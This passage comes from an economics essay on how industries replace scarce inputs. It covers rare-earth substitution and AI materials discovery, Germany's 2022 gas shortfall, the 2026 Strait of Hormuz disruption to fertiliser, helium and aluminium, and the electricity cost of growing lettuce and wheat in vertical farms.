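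That conclusion seems too strong. Few buyers need a substitute that works as well, and many will accept something heavier or less efficient when the price of the original is high. The survey lists copper among the metals without good substitutes, yet car makers are replacing it with aluminium. Magnet users gave up rare earths after 2010 faster than the survey's ratings suggested. Graedel and colleagues did allow for new technologies that make a metal unnecessary, but expected them to arrive slowly.

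Europium shows how such a technology can make a rating obsolete. It produced the red light in fluorescent lamps and old television screens better than any other element. Then LED lamps and flat screens replaced both products, and by 2018 Binnemans and colleagues no longer considered europium critical. They also forecast that neodymium would soon be the only critical rare earth. That forecast now looks wrong, since the licences of 2025 caused shortages of dysprosium and terbium. Lists of critical metals reflect the products and politics of their time, so they are a poor guide to which metals will be hard to replace in 20 years.

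### Searching for new materials with AI

AI could find substitutes that human researchers have missed. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 appeared to be stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. That year, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generates candidate materials with requested properties, including strong magnetism without scarce elements.

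Chemists found serious faults in this early work. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's crystals and found little evidence that any were new, credible and useful. Another group concluded that the Berkeley laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of its reported successes were probably known compounds with their atoms mixed at random, rather than in the order predicted. A critic made a similar objection to the compound Microsoft synthesised to test MatterGen. AI has improved a great deal since, so these faults may not last, but they show why a count of predicted crystals is a poor measure of progress.

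Besides having a stable crystal structure, a useful magnet must be strongly magnetic, stay magnetic when hot and resist having its magnetisation reversed. This resistance depends on the size and boundaries of the magnet's grains, which predictions for a perfect crystal leave out. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to compile a database of over 67,000 magnetic compounds and identified 25 candidates for testing that had not been recognised as magnetic at high temperatures. In 2024, the British company Materials Nexus announced that it had used AI to design a rare-earth-free magnet and had made it within three months, but it did not publish enough measurements to compare the magnet with neodymium ones.

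None of these materials seems to have reached industrial-scale production by late 2026. The time from discovery to production varies widely. Neodymium magnets went on sale within a few years of their invention in the early 1980s, partly because manufacturers could adapt equipment they already used for samarium–cobalt magnets. Iron phosphate batteries took over 20 years to become common in cars. Researchers have studied iron nitride, a magnetic material without rare earths, since 1972. Niron Magnetics began building its first large factory for it in 2025, with a planned output of 1,500 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the neodymium magnet market.

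AI may therefore help sooner by redesigning products around materials that factories already make in bulk. *Sustainable metals*, a 2024 review of how to cut emissions from metal production, predicts that most large-scale solutions will use existing materials and modified equipment. Automated engineers could redesign thousands of motors at once to use ferrite magnets, which would save much of the two or three years that research took after 2010. Durability tests, safety approvals and new production lines would be harder to speed up.

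## Sudden supply losses in Germany in 2022 and the Gulf in 2026

Most users of rare earths had a year or more to redesign their products after 2010. Germany lost its Russian gas within one summer, in 2022, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 stopped most of the Gulf's gas and fertiliser exports within weeks. Both shocks tested how far industry can substitute when it has little time to invest.

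### Two ways of predicting the damage

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that a small change in the supply of an input changes total output by roughly the input's share of costs times the percentage change in its supply. If gas makes up 1% of an economy's costs and 20% of it disappears, output should fall by 0.2%. This is because competition among buyers sets the price of gas at the value the last unit adds to output, which is what the economy loses without that unit.

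This works only for the first units lost. As gas becomes scarcer, companies have to give up more valuable uses, and the price rises. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi added a correction in 2019. In its simplest form, it replaces the original cost share with the average of the shares before and after the shock:

loss ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × shortfall

The table applies the first section's formula for a whole economy to a 20% shortfall of gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) also uses this example. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low, the price of gas rises steeply, which increases both gas's share and the loss.

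| σ | Loss of output | Rise in relative price of gas | Gas share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.25-fold | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9-fold | 7% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 87-fold | 41% |
| 0 | 20% | no limit | 100% |

At σ = 0.1 the approximation gives 4% × 20% = 0.8%, close to the exact 0.7%. The table also shows why a small disagreement about σ can lead to a large disagreement about the damage. The damage also depends on gas's starting share of costs. If that share were 2%, roughly the same as oil's, the loss at σ = 0.05 would be 4.5%.

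*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) presents Hulten's theorem as a long-run result, which assumes that workers have already moved to where they are most needed. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), companies commit to purchases before a shock and cannot change them immediately, so the failure of one industry can cost more than its share of the economy suggests.

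### The forecasts of 2022

Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine and had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Less than two weeks after the invasion, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, including Baqaee, estimated that a complete stop to Russian gas imports would cost Germany 1% to 3% of GDP in the first year. Their highest model result was 2.3%, the same as the simple formula gives for a 30% shortfall at σ = 0.1. They rounded it up to 3% because the model left out some effects, such as job losses caused by people spending less.

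Industry leaders thought substitution was practically impossible. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Many people feared a cascade in which a lack of gas would stop glass production, which would stop the supply of medicine bottles, and so on. Studies for trade unions predicted losses of 6% to 12% of GDP, and one for a business association predicted 12.7%. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated 5.1%. Most academic economists in an April survey expected no more than 5%.

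The simple formula gives an 11% loss for a 30% gas shortfall at σ = 0.05, so a difference of 0.05 in σ could explain the gap between the 2% and 12% estimates. But an 11% loss would also mean that gas accounted for 90% of all spending, which is hard to believe. The unions' and industry's forecasts therefore required either an implausible gas price or a severe recession on top of the gas shortage. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called relying on the economists' models "irresponsible", and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

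### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Russia began to cut deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them on 31 August. From July to March, Germany's imports of Russian gas fell by an amount equal to 41% of its earlier gas consumption. Extra imports from other countries made up 33 percentage points of this loss. About half of them came from Norway, and most of the rest was LNG delivered through terminals in neighbouring countries. A 20% fall in consumption covered the remaining shortfall and left gas to refill storage.

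German industry cut its gas use by 26%, and households and small businesses cut theirs by 17%. Power stations saved only 2%, because repairs at French nuclear reactors and a drought had made electricity scarce. Some glass makers switched their furnaces to oil. BASF made less ammonia at its main German site and imported it from plants abroad, including one in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. Only about 300 products account for 90% of German industry's gas use, and most are traded worldwide, so companies can save gas by importing them instead of making them in Germany.

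Output in chemicals, metals, paper, glass and refining fell by nearly 20%, but the rest of German industry produced only slightly less than before, so the feared cascade did not happen. GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year and then stagnated.

Gas's share of national spending rose from about 1% to a peak of about 4%. In the simple formula, a 20% cut in use and a fourfold rise in the share imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.14 and an output loss of only 0.5%. This σ is rough, partly because a rush to fill storage added to the price rise and made substitution look harder than it was. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper, suspects that many Germans also saved gas out of a sense of duty, which would make substitution look easier than it was.

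The German government helped people pay their energy bills without removing the incentive to save. Suppose a household used to burn 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and now faced a price of 25 cents, 13 cents above the government's reference price of 12 cents. It received a credit of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of its old use. The credit was €1,040 however much energy the household now used, so it still saved 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut.

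### Production abroad, mild weather and lasting losses

Moll and Schularick had helped to write the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own work. Critics object that Germany shifted the problem to other countries, that the weather was favorable, and that the damage came later.

The first objection is largely true. According to Hamilton, German pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but net imports fell by only about 2 billion, because Germany passed much less gas on to its neighbours. Those neighbours cut their own use, and gas demand across the European Union fell by 18%. European buyers also outbid others for LNG. Asian LNG imports dropped from 273 to 252 million tonnes, though China's slow recovery from the pandemic may explain part of that. Importing ammonia works well for Germany, but it would not help if the whole world were short of gas. The German episode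 is therefore better evidence about trade than about how little gas a chemical plant can use.

Mild weather explains much less of the saving. Moll and colleagues attribute 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved in 2022, or 13%, to warmth. Their baseline already allows for a warming climate. If the baseline were the average of the previous ten years, the weather would account for about a fifth.

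They also argue that Germany could have coped with a cutoff in April 2022. Its storage sites were about 65% full at the end of the following winter, and the Russian gas it had bought since April amounted to about 40% of storage capacity. Without that gas, the sites would have been about 25% full, if nothing else had changed. But prices would probably have risen sooner and further.

The evidence on lasting losses is mixed. Germany's economy grew 1.9% in 2022, but pre-war forecasts were around 4%, and estimates of the first-year loss run as high as 4% of GDP. Real GDP also leaves out part of the loss. Germany imports nearly all its gas, so when the price rose, Germans had to exchange more of what they produced for each unit of gas.

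German heavy industry had not recovered by March 2026, when output in energy-intensive industries was 15.2% lower than in February 2022 (Clean Energy Wire, *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*). Output fell 18.1% in chemicals and 25% in glass and ceramics (Particle.news, *Germany’s Energy-Intensive Industry Output Down 15% Since 2022, Destatis Says*). These industries also lost about 53,200 jobs (Chemical Processing, *German energy intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs*, 2026). Chemical companies have closed or are closing about 7 million tonnes of German capacity, and in early 2026 gas still cost 3.3 times as much in Europe as in the United States (王, *德国化工上半年产量跌3%，VCI警告结构性困局远未解除*, 2026).

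Besides gas, *German chemical industry with decline in sales and employment* (2026) points to a sharp rise in Chinese exports to Europe as a cause. German industry as a whole produced 9.5% less than in February 2022. Since energy-intensive industries make up only about a sixth of this output, the rest must have shrunk by about 8%, mostly after gas had become much cheaper again. Their decline looks more like the result of weak demand and foreign competition than a delayed cascade.

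Bachmann and colleagues' forecast was therefore about right for the first year, and the predictions of collapse were wrong. But some of the substitution consisted of giving up German production, much of which has not come back.

### The Strait of Hormuz since February

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about 138 ships a day used it, carrying about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Commercial traffic collapsed after fighting escalated in late February 2026. The strait reopened in June, but the American fertiliser industry warned that supplies would recover slowly, according to Southeast AgNET's *TFI Responds to Strait of Hormuz Reopening* (2026).

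The reopening did not last, and by August Iranian and American blockades were again restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz (The Jerusalem Post, *Fewer than 20 vessels cross Strait of Hormuz amid blockades*). Only two tankers crossed on 24 August, the fewest commodity vessels in a day since early May (Offshore Engineer, *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low*, 2026). Seven ships crossed on 10 September (Al-Monitor, *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows*, 2026), including one carrying fertiliser out of the Gulf.

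The Strait of Hormuz was still mostly closed in early December. American forces were blocking Iranian oil exports, and Iran was attacking merchant ships. About eight ships a day were crossing with their transponders on, 6% of the pre-war level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). This count understates the flow of oil because many tankers switch off the transponders that reveal their position, according to Tan's *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (2026). An analyst cited by EconoTimes estimated the flow at 10 to 12 million barrels a day, which would be roughly half the pre-war level.

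The International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, compared the exports of seven Gulf countries in April 2026 with those of April 2025. Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) summarises the results.

| Product | Change in Gulf export volume | Did other exporters cover the loss? |
|---|---|---|
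| LNG | −95% | no |
| Urea, a nitrogen fertiliser | −83% | no |
| Methanol | −80% | no |
| Ammonia | −75% | yes |
| Polypropylene, a plastic | −24% | yes |

The Gulf countries' combined export volume of 12 important products, including crude oil and aluminium, fell by 54%. The total value of their exports fell by only 21%, partly because the shortage raised prices. Other exporters shipped more of 10 of the 12 products, but fully replaced the lost supply only for ammonia and polypropylene. Japan had bought 91% of its crude oil from the Gulf countries, and its total crude imports fell by 64%. Thailand's crude imports rose by 62% because its refiners moved quickly to buy elsewhere.

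### Urea, helium and aluminium

Urea, helium and aluminium from the Gulf are shipped through Hormuz, and producing them there takes a great deal of natural gas or gas-fired electricity. Buyers of the three products had very different options when supply fell. The helium column and the production shares in the table are approximate.

| | Urea | Helium | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf share | a quarter to a third of world trade | about a third of world output, nearly all from Qatar | 8% to 9% of world output |
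| Price in 2026 | up 80% from February to April, back near pre-war level by September | mostly private contracts | about $3,100 a tonne in July, $2,840 in December |
| Stocks | last for months if dry | liquid helium lasts about six weeks in a shipping container | last for years |
| Other suppliers | many, limited by gas and export curbs | few, mainly the United States, Algeria and Russia | many, including scrap dealers |
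| Substitutes | other nitrogen fertilisers, manure, smaller doses | recycling, but few other gases | steel, plastics, copper |

The price of urea passed $850 a tonne in April, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. The Gulf's lost exports were between a fifth and just over a quarter of world urea trade, but perhaps 6% to 8% of world supply, because most countries make much of their own. If buyers used that much less when the price rose by 80%, σ was very roughly 0.1 over these first two months. The estimate is crude because some buyers drew on stocks and other producers exported more.

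Overall, fertiliser prices rose less than in 2021 and 2022. The World Bank attributes this to northern farmers having already bought much of what they needed, natural gas prices rising less sharply than after the invasion of Ukraine, and exporters sending a growing share of Gulf fertiliser out by land. Gulf shipments were still largely halted in mid-September, yet nitrogen prices were close to their pre-war level, according to *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington. This is strong evidence of substitution, but fertiliser buying is also slow in September, and IFPRI warns that prices could rise again when farmers start buying.

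Phosphate fertiliser stayed expensive because of a shortage of sulphur, whose price had already doubled between January and April. Factories use sulphuric acid to turn phosphate rock into a form that plants can absorb. Most sulphur is a by-product of cleaning oil and gas, so producers do not extract more oil just because sulphur is expensive. However, farmers can often skip phosphate for a season because soil holds a reserve of it from earlier years, whereas it holds much less usable nitrogen.

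Helium is also a by-product of natural gas. The two collect underground together, and Qatar separates the helium at the plants that liquefy gas for export. When LNG exports fell by 95%, helium exports probably fell about as steeply. Companies elsewhere cannot quickly produce more, because their output depends on which gas fields they already work. Air contains helium too, but a plant would have to process nearly 200,000 cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of helium.

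Chip factories need helium mainly to control temperature. A machine cuts circuits into a silicon wafer by bombarding it with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. The wafer rests on a cooled plate, but the two touch at only a few points, and the vacuum between them conducts no heat. The machine therefore feeds a little helium into the gaps. Without it, parts of the wafer would overheat and the plasma would cut them to the wrong depth. Helium atoms are light and fast, so they carry heat about six times as well as nitrogen. They also don't react with other materials, so a small leak into the chamber does no harm. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it burns and reacts with the materials on the wafer.

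Factories can capture and clean used helium, but installing the equipment takes months, so in a sudden shortage they depend more on other users cutting back. Chip makers use perhaps a quarter of the world's helium. If a third of supply disappears, they can keep their full amount only if everyone else uses about 45% less. Balloon sellers can cut back, and so can many welders, who can switch to argon. It is harder for hospitals, because the magnets in most MRI scanners need liquid helium. Chip makers can usually outbid other users, as helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. They rarely publish how much helium they have in stock, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to halting production.

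Aluminium was the easiest to replace. Gulf smelters were attacked and had trouble importing alumina, but world output fell by only about 1%. Metal in warehouses does not spoil, and traders can move it by truck. By December aluminium was cheaper than in July, although the strait was still mostly closed. The smelters could take longer to recover, because the metal in a cell solidifies if the power fails for more than a few hours.

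### Fertiliser and the 2026 harvest

Less fertiliser does not reduce a harvest in proportion. Suppose a hectare of wheat yields 4 tonnes without nitrogen fertiliser and at most 8 tonnes with 160 kilograms of nitrogen, and each extra kilogram helps less than the one before:

yield = 8 − 4 × (1 − N/160)²

If wheat sells for $200 a tonne and urea costs $470 a tonne, a farmer earns the most by applying 144 kg of nitrogen. If urea costs $850, the most profitable dose is 130 kg. The farmer then uses 9% less nitrogen but harvests only 1.2% less wheat, a smaller loss than bad weather often causes. On the same field, a poor farmer who can afford only 20 kg and loses half of it harvests 9% less. A modest world shortage can therefore do serious local harm if it falls on farmers who already use little fertilizer.

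The 2026 harvest is a weak test of this because many northern farmers had their fertiliser before the strait closed. The shortage mainly affected crops sown later, some of which will not ripen until 2027. At the end of October, analysts were still warning that harvests could shrink (Rahman, 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*). *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) also describes a future danger. If prices are high again in the next planting season, the second year could be worse than the first because farmers and traders will have smaller stocks to draw on.

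### What made an input replaceable within months

Other suppliers did more than new technology to replace the lost supplies. In Germany, imports from elsewhere replaced far more Russian gas than factories saved by changing fuel. In the Gulf crisis, buyers could replace ammonia and polypropylene by April because producers elsewhere had spare capacity. LNG producers elsewhere did not have enough, and building a liquefaction plant takes years.

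Lost supplies of by-products are harder to replace than those of main products. Urea factories run at full capacity when prices are high, but high prices do little to increase the supply of helium or sulphur, just as they did little for dysprosium. Storage also helps a great deal, and aluminium is much easier to store than helium. When neither new supply nor stocks are available, the outcome depends on whether some users can easily do without the material. In Germany, households turned down the heating and BASF bought ammonia abroad, but a chip factory has no such option for the helium that cools its wafers.

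Full automation could make such shocks less harmful, because spare factories and stockpiles would cost less to build. But they would tie up money. At a 30% interest rate, which a robot boom might bring, storing $100 worth of urea for a year would cost $30 in interest alone. A fast-growing automated economy might therefore hold smaller reserves than today's economy, unless governments paid for larger ones.

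## Growing food with electricity in place of land

The nitrogen fertiliser that ran short in 2026 is a substitute for land. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. Farmers in the 19th century got usable nitrogen from manure, from clover and beans (whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen), and from imports of Peruvian guano (seabird droppings) and nitrate from the Chilean desert. Clover and grazing took up land that could have grown food, and the guano and nitrate deposits were finite. Factories eased both limits by using energy to make fertiliser. Vertical farms grow crops indoors under lamps, with the aim of replacing nearly all the land.

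### Fertiliser from air and gas

Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, dates the breakthrough to 13 October 1908, when the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia from its elements:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction needs high pressure, high temperature and an iron catalyst. Carl Bosch of BASF turned it into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in 1913. Most Haber–Bosch plants now get their hydrogen from natural gas, which they also burn for heat. An efficient plant uses about 28 gigajoules of gas, or 7.8 MWh, per tonne of ammonia. The first plants used over 100 gigajoules, and the minimum for a plant that starts from gas is about 20, so plants have already made most of the possible savings.

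Chile's mines supplied about half a million tonnes of nitrogen a year at their peak. Factories now supply farmers with over 200 times as much, using roughly 1% of the world's energy. Smil, in *Detonator of the population explosion*, estimated that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without factory-made nitrogen. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* puts the share at 44% for 2000 and 48% for 2008. If fertiliser accounts for 48% of all food, growing the same food without it would take nearly twice as much cropland, or very roughly another 1.4 billion hectares. In practice, people would also eat less meat and farmers would plant more beans and clover.

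The wheat field in the earlier fertiliser-price example yields 4 tonnes per hectare without nitrogen fertiliser and nearly 8 tonnes with 144 kg of nitrogen. Making the ammonia to supply that nitrogen takes about 1.4 MWh of gas. Growing the extra 4 tonnes without fertiliser would take a second hectare, so the fertiliser in effect replaces a hectare of land, using 0.34 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of gas per extra kilogram of wheat. An ammonia plant can also make its hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, which brings the total to about 10 MWh per tonne of ammonia. Fertiliser for one hectare would then need the output of about 18 square metres of solar farm.

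Replacing land with fertiliser takes so little energy because the sun still supplies nearly all the energy in the crop. But on this field, nitrogen beyond 160 kg adds nothing to the harvest, and many farmers in rich countries are already close to the point where more nitrogen stops raising yields. Growing much more food on the same land would mean giving plants more light than the sun provides.

### Lettuce under lamps

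In a vertical farm, plants grow on stacked shelves in a closed building, with their roots in water that contains nutrients. LED lamps replace sunlight. The University of Surrey's *Can vertical farms really feed the UK sustainably?* reports a yield of 97 kg of lettuce per square metre, compared with 3.3 kg in a field. Vertical farms also use far less water than fields and don't need good soil.

Vertical farms need much more energy, however. The table converts figures from *Vertical farming* (Pennisi, Gianquinto and colleagues, 2025), a review of published research and company data. The figures for fields and simple greenhouses cover various vegetables.

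| How the crop grows | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Simple greenhouse | 0.1–0.5 kWh |
| Open field | 0.3–1.1 kWh |
| Dutch greenhouse with lamps | 5 kWh |
| Vertical farm | 8–12 kWh |
| Vertical farm, theoretical best | 3.3 kWh |

A 2021 survey of growers found a much higher average of 38.8 kWh per kilogram for vertical farms, against 5.4 kWh for greenhouses, according to Agritecture's *Vertical Farms Have The Vision, But Do They Have The Energy?* Small farms with old lamps may explain part of the difference. Vertical farms compare better in harsh climates. Closed greenhouses in Saudi Arabia, for example, need about 8 kWh per kilogram of tomatoes to keep out the heat.

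Labour can cost a vertical farm more than electricity. *Toward Sustainable Vertical Farming* (Ceccanti, Bischi and colleagues, 2025) modelled a small farm in Trondheim, Shanghai and Dubai under 162 combinations of climate, insulation and growing conditions. Labour made up 39% of running costs in Trondheim, 35% in Dubai and 25% in Shanghai, while electricity made up about 12% to 19%. With the best settings, a kilogram of lettuce cost $6.38 in Trondheim and $4.57 in Shanghai.

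In the model, each kilogram takes four minutes of work, which costs $2.23 at Norwegian wages and $0.97 at Chinese ones. Free labour would reduce the cost per kilogram to about $4.15 in Trondheim and $3.60 in Shanghai. Farmers sell field lettuce for around $0.50 per kilogram, according to *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025). Most of the remaining cost is for lamps, rent on the building, seeds and packaging, and full automation could make many of these cheaper too. But even at the setting that used the least electricity, the farm needed 5 kWh per kilogram. At 10 cents per kWh, that electricity costs $0.50, about the price of a kilogram of field lettuce.

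### Failures and survivors

Investors have put several billion dollars into vertical farming in North America since 2015, and many of them lost their money. Move the Needle's *Whatever happened to the vertical farming revolution?* (2026) lists the best-known failures. Infarm, a Berlin company that grew herbs in supermarkets, withdrew from several European countries, and its Dutch subsidiary went bankrupt in 2023. Bowery Farming closed in 2024 after raising over $700 million. AeroFarms and Plenty both went through bankruptcy.

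The failures continued in 2026. 80 Acres Farms of Ohio shut down in August after a possible sale fell through (Wenk, 2026, *Vertical farming startup shuts down metro Atlanta operations*). It filed for liquidation with debts of $100 million to $500 million (Law360, *Urban Farm Startup 80 Acres Files Ch. 7 With $100M-Plus Debt*). AeroFarms survived because an affiliate of the investment firm Palm Ventures bought it in April. Inklebarger (2026), in *Indoor ag firm AeroFarms finds new lifeline with Palm Ventures*, sees the sale as part of an industry shift towards profitability and energy efficiency.

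Electricity was only one cause of the collapse of vertical farming companies such as Infarm and Bowery. Pennisi and colleagues cite an analysis that blames poor management at Infarm, and they report that Bowery blamed a pest outbreak. But high power costs left these companies little room for mistakes. Ritchie, in *Vertical farming*, calculates that at a British electricity price of 25 pence per kWh, the power for a kilogram of lettuce costs about £3.10, roughly the price of the lettuce itself. When the electricity price passed 40 pence in 2023, the power cost £5.

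### From electricity to a kilogram of wheat

Lettuce is about 95% water and provides few calories. Wheat supplies about a fifth of the calories people eat, but a kilogram of it contains far more plant matter than a kilogram of lettuce, so it needs more light from the lamps to grow. The table shows what happens to one kWh between the lamp and the grain. Light is made of particles called photons, and a mole of photons is about 6 × 10²³ of them.

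| Step | Assumption | Result of 1 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to light | 3 millionths of a mole of photons per joule | 10.8 moles of photons |
| Light to plant matter | 1 gram of dry matter per mole | 10.8 g of dry plant |
| Plant matter to grain | half the plant is grain | 5.4 g of dry grain |
| Dry grain to market grain | 14% water | 6.3 g of wheat |

At 6.3 grams of wheat per kWh of lighting, the lamps use about 160 kWh per kilogram. Lamps account for roughly 70% of a vertical farm's energy use, and most of the rest goes to cooling and drying the air. The total is therefore about 230 kWh per kilogram.

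These are favourable assumptions. The lamps turn about 60% of their electricity into light, as good modern ones do. Vertical farms now average only 0.55 grams of dry lettuce per mole of photons, and Pennisi and colleagues put the achievable level for most crops at 0.8 to 1 gram. A kilogram of wheat contains about 4 kWh of food energy, so the farm would convert 1.8% of its electricity into food. Lovat and colleagues consider 1% to 2% the best current practice. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses a higher figure, 393 kWh per dry kilogram, or about 340 kWh per kilogram of market wheat. At that rate, growing 77 million tonnes a year would take about seven times as much electricity as the United States generates.

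The electricity to grow a kilogram of wheat indoors would cost $9.20 at 4 cents per kWh, the price a new American aluminium smelter needs, and $23 at 10 cents. Wheat has sold for roughly $0.20 to $0.25 a kilogram in recent years, so the electricity alone would cost about 40 times as much as the wheat at 4 cents per kWh and 100 times as much at 10 cents. In an experiment described in Low-tech Magazine (2021), one square metre of indoor wheat used 2,577 kWh in a year. Including the equipment, a loaf of bread cost 345 euros.

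### The yields that made indoor wheat look promising

Much of the interest in indoor wheat comes from *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms*, in which Asseng, Guarin and colleagues calculated that a ten-layer building covering one hectare could produce 700 tonnes a year, and as much as 1,940 tonnes under ideal conditions. Those yields are about 220 and 600 times the world average of 3.2 tonnes per hectare. Infarm later projected 117 tonnes per hectare from its own trials, according to Farmers Weekly's *Vertical farm projects 117t/ha yields for indoor-grown wheat*.

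Nobody has run such a building, although Asseng and colleagues describe the 700 tonnes as measured. They multiplied the yield of a single crop in an earlier experiment, about 14 tonnes per hectare, by five harvests a year and ten layers. The multiplication is reasonable, since wheat can ripen in 70 days under long hours of bright light. Ritchie reports that expenses in the study, mostly for energy, came to about 50 times the value of the crop at 2019 prices. Indoor wheat still lost money in a scenario for 2050 that assumed electricity at 2 cents a kilowatt-hour and much higher wheat prices.

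The high yields also depend on very bright light, which plants use less efficiently. Sørensen, Olsen and Colley (2021), in *Comparing the environmental sustainability of vertical and conventional wheat farming*, take a light input of 50 megajoules per square metre a day from the study. With 60% efficient lamps, this comes to about 1,160 kWh per kilogram at the lower yield and 420 kWh at the higher one. If the 50 megajoules refer to full sunlight, of which plants can use only about half, the figures are 580 and 210 kWh. All four figures exceed the 160 kWh for light calculated above, so a real indoor wheat farm would probably use more than 230 kWh per kilogram in total.

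### How cheap electricity would have to be

If full automation made everything in a vertical farm free except the electricity, a crop would be profitable to grow there once the electricity needed to grow it cost less than the price field farmers get for it.

| Crop | Electricity per kg | Farm price per kg | Highest electricity price at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 10 kWh | $0.50 | 5 cents per kWh |
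| Tomatoes | 12.5 kWh | $0.50 | 4 cents per kWh |
| Wheat | 230 kWh | about $0.23 | 0.1 cents per kWh |
| Wheat at the biological limit | 40 kWh | about $0.23 | 0.6 cents per kWh |

Growing lettuce and tomatoes indoors could plausibly be profitable. New solar and wind farms produce electricity for about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Lovat and colleagues cite projections of 1 to 2 cents by 2050. Indoor growers can also charge more than the average farm price, because they can sell fresh lettuce in a northern city in January. Wheat keeps well and is cheap to ship, so there is little to gain from growing it near the buyer.

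The last row of the table uses Lovat and colleagues' estimate that plants could turn at most about 10% of a farm's energy into food, even with perfect lamps and no cooling. Ritchie notes that the cost of LED light has fallen about tenfold per decade. That makes lamps cheaper to buy, but their efficiency can improve by a factor of only 1.7, because they already turn 60% of their electricity into light. Further gains have to come from the plants. In *Think sink, not source*, Meeuws, Heeling and colleagues (2025) argue that indoor lettuce and tomatoes are already close to the limit of what the plants can store and transport, so more light would not help much without new varieties. Automated plant breeding might produce them, but wheat grown with 40 kWh per kilogram would still need $0.80 of electricity per kilogram at 2 cents per kWh.

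Indoor farming puts a ceiling on the price of wheat, much as aluminium does for copper, but the ceiling is far above today's price. Good wheat land now rents for a few hundred dollars per hectare a year. With electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, rent on land that yields 8 tonnes per hectare would have to reach about $70,000 before indoor wheat could compete. If breeders reached the biological limit and electricity fell to 1 cent, the ceiling on rent would be only about $1,600. Very cheap electricity could therefore limit how much landowners gain from automation, even if nobody grew wheat indoors.

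### The solar panels behind an indoor field

A hectare of ten-layer indoor wheat that yields 700 tonnes would use about 160 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Lovat and colleagues calculate that a typical solar farm produces about 100 kWh per square metre a year, or 1 gigawatt-hour per hectare, so the building would need about 160 hectares of solar farm. Counting the land for both the building and the solar farm, indoor wheat yields about 4.3 tonnes per hectare, somewhat more than the world average but only about half the yield of a good European field. If the wheat needs 340 kWh per kilogram, as *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* implies, the yield drops to 2.9 tonnes per hectare, below the world average.

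Adding more layers would do little to change this, because each layer needs its own electricity. Powering indoor wheat with solar farms mostly moves the land use elsewhere, which can still be useful because solar panels can stand in a desert where wheat would not grow. Nuclear power would save nearly all the land, but the wheat would still need 230 kWh per kilogram and be just as unaffordable.

Growing lettuce in vertical farms could save land, but powering them with solar farms would reduce the saving. *Vertical farming as a land sparing strategy* finds that 590 hectares of vertical farms could meet British demand for lettuce and free 3,410 hectares of farmland. At 10 kWh per kilogram, they would need about 1,700 hectares of solar farm at Lovat and colleagues' average output, and more in Britain's weaker sunlight. That would offset at least half of the saving.

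Vertical farms can also shift land use elsewhere through the materials they use. In a comparison of British and Spanish lettuce, vertical farming had twice the land-use impact of field farming, according to Anthropocene's *Are vertical farms really the answer?* (2025). This is probably because the vertical farm started its seedlings in plugs of fibre from jute, a field crop.

### Protein from hydrogen

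Plants waste most of the light they receive, so it may be better to grow food without them. Some bacteria live on hydrogen, carbon dioxide and ammonia, and a factory can make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. In 2016, Chong Liu, Daniel Nocera and colleagues at Harvard found that about half of the electrical energy in such a system ended up in bacteria when they supplied pure carbon dioxide. The figure for indoor wheat is less than 2%.

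A kilogram of dried bacteria contains about 6 kWh of energy, so making one would take about 12 kWh of electricity at that efficiency. Obtaining carbon dioxide, cooling the tanks and drying the product might bring the total to 20 kWh. One hectare of solar farm could then supply about 50 tonnes of dried bacteria a year, over six times the weight of wheat from a good field of the same size, with several times as much protein per kilogram.

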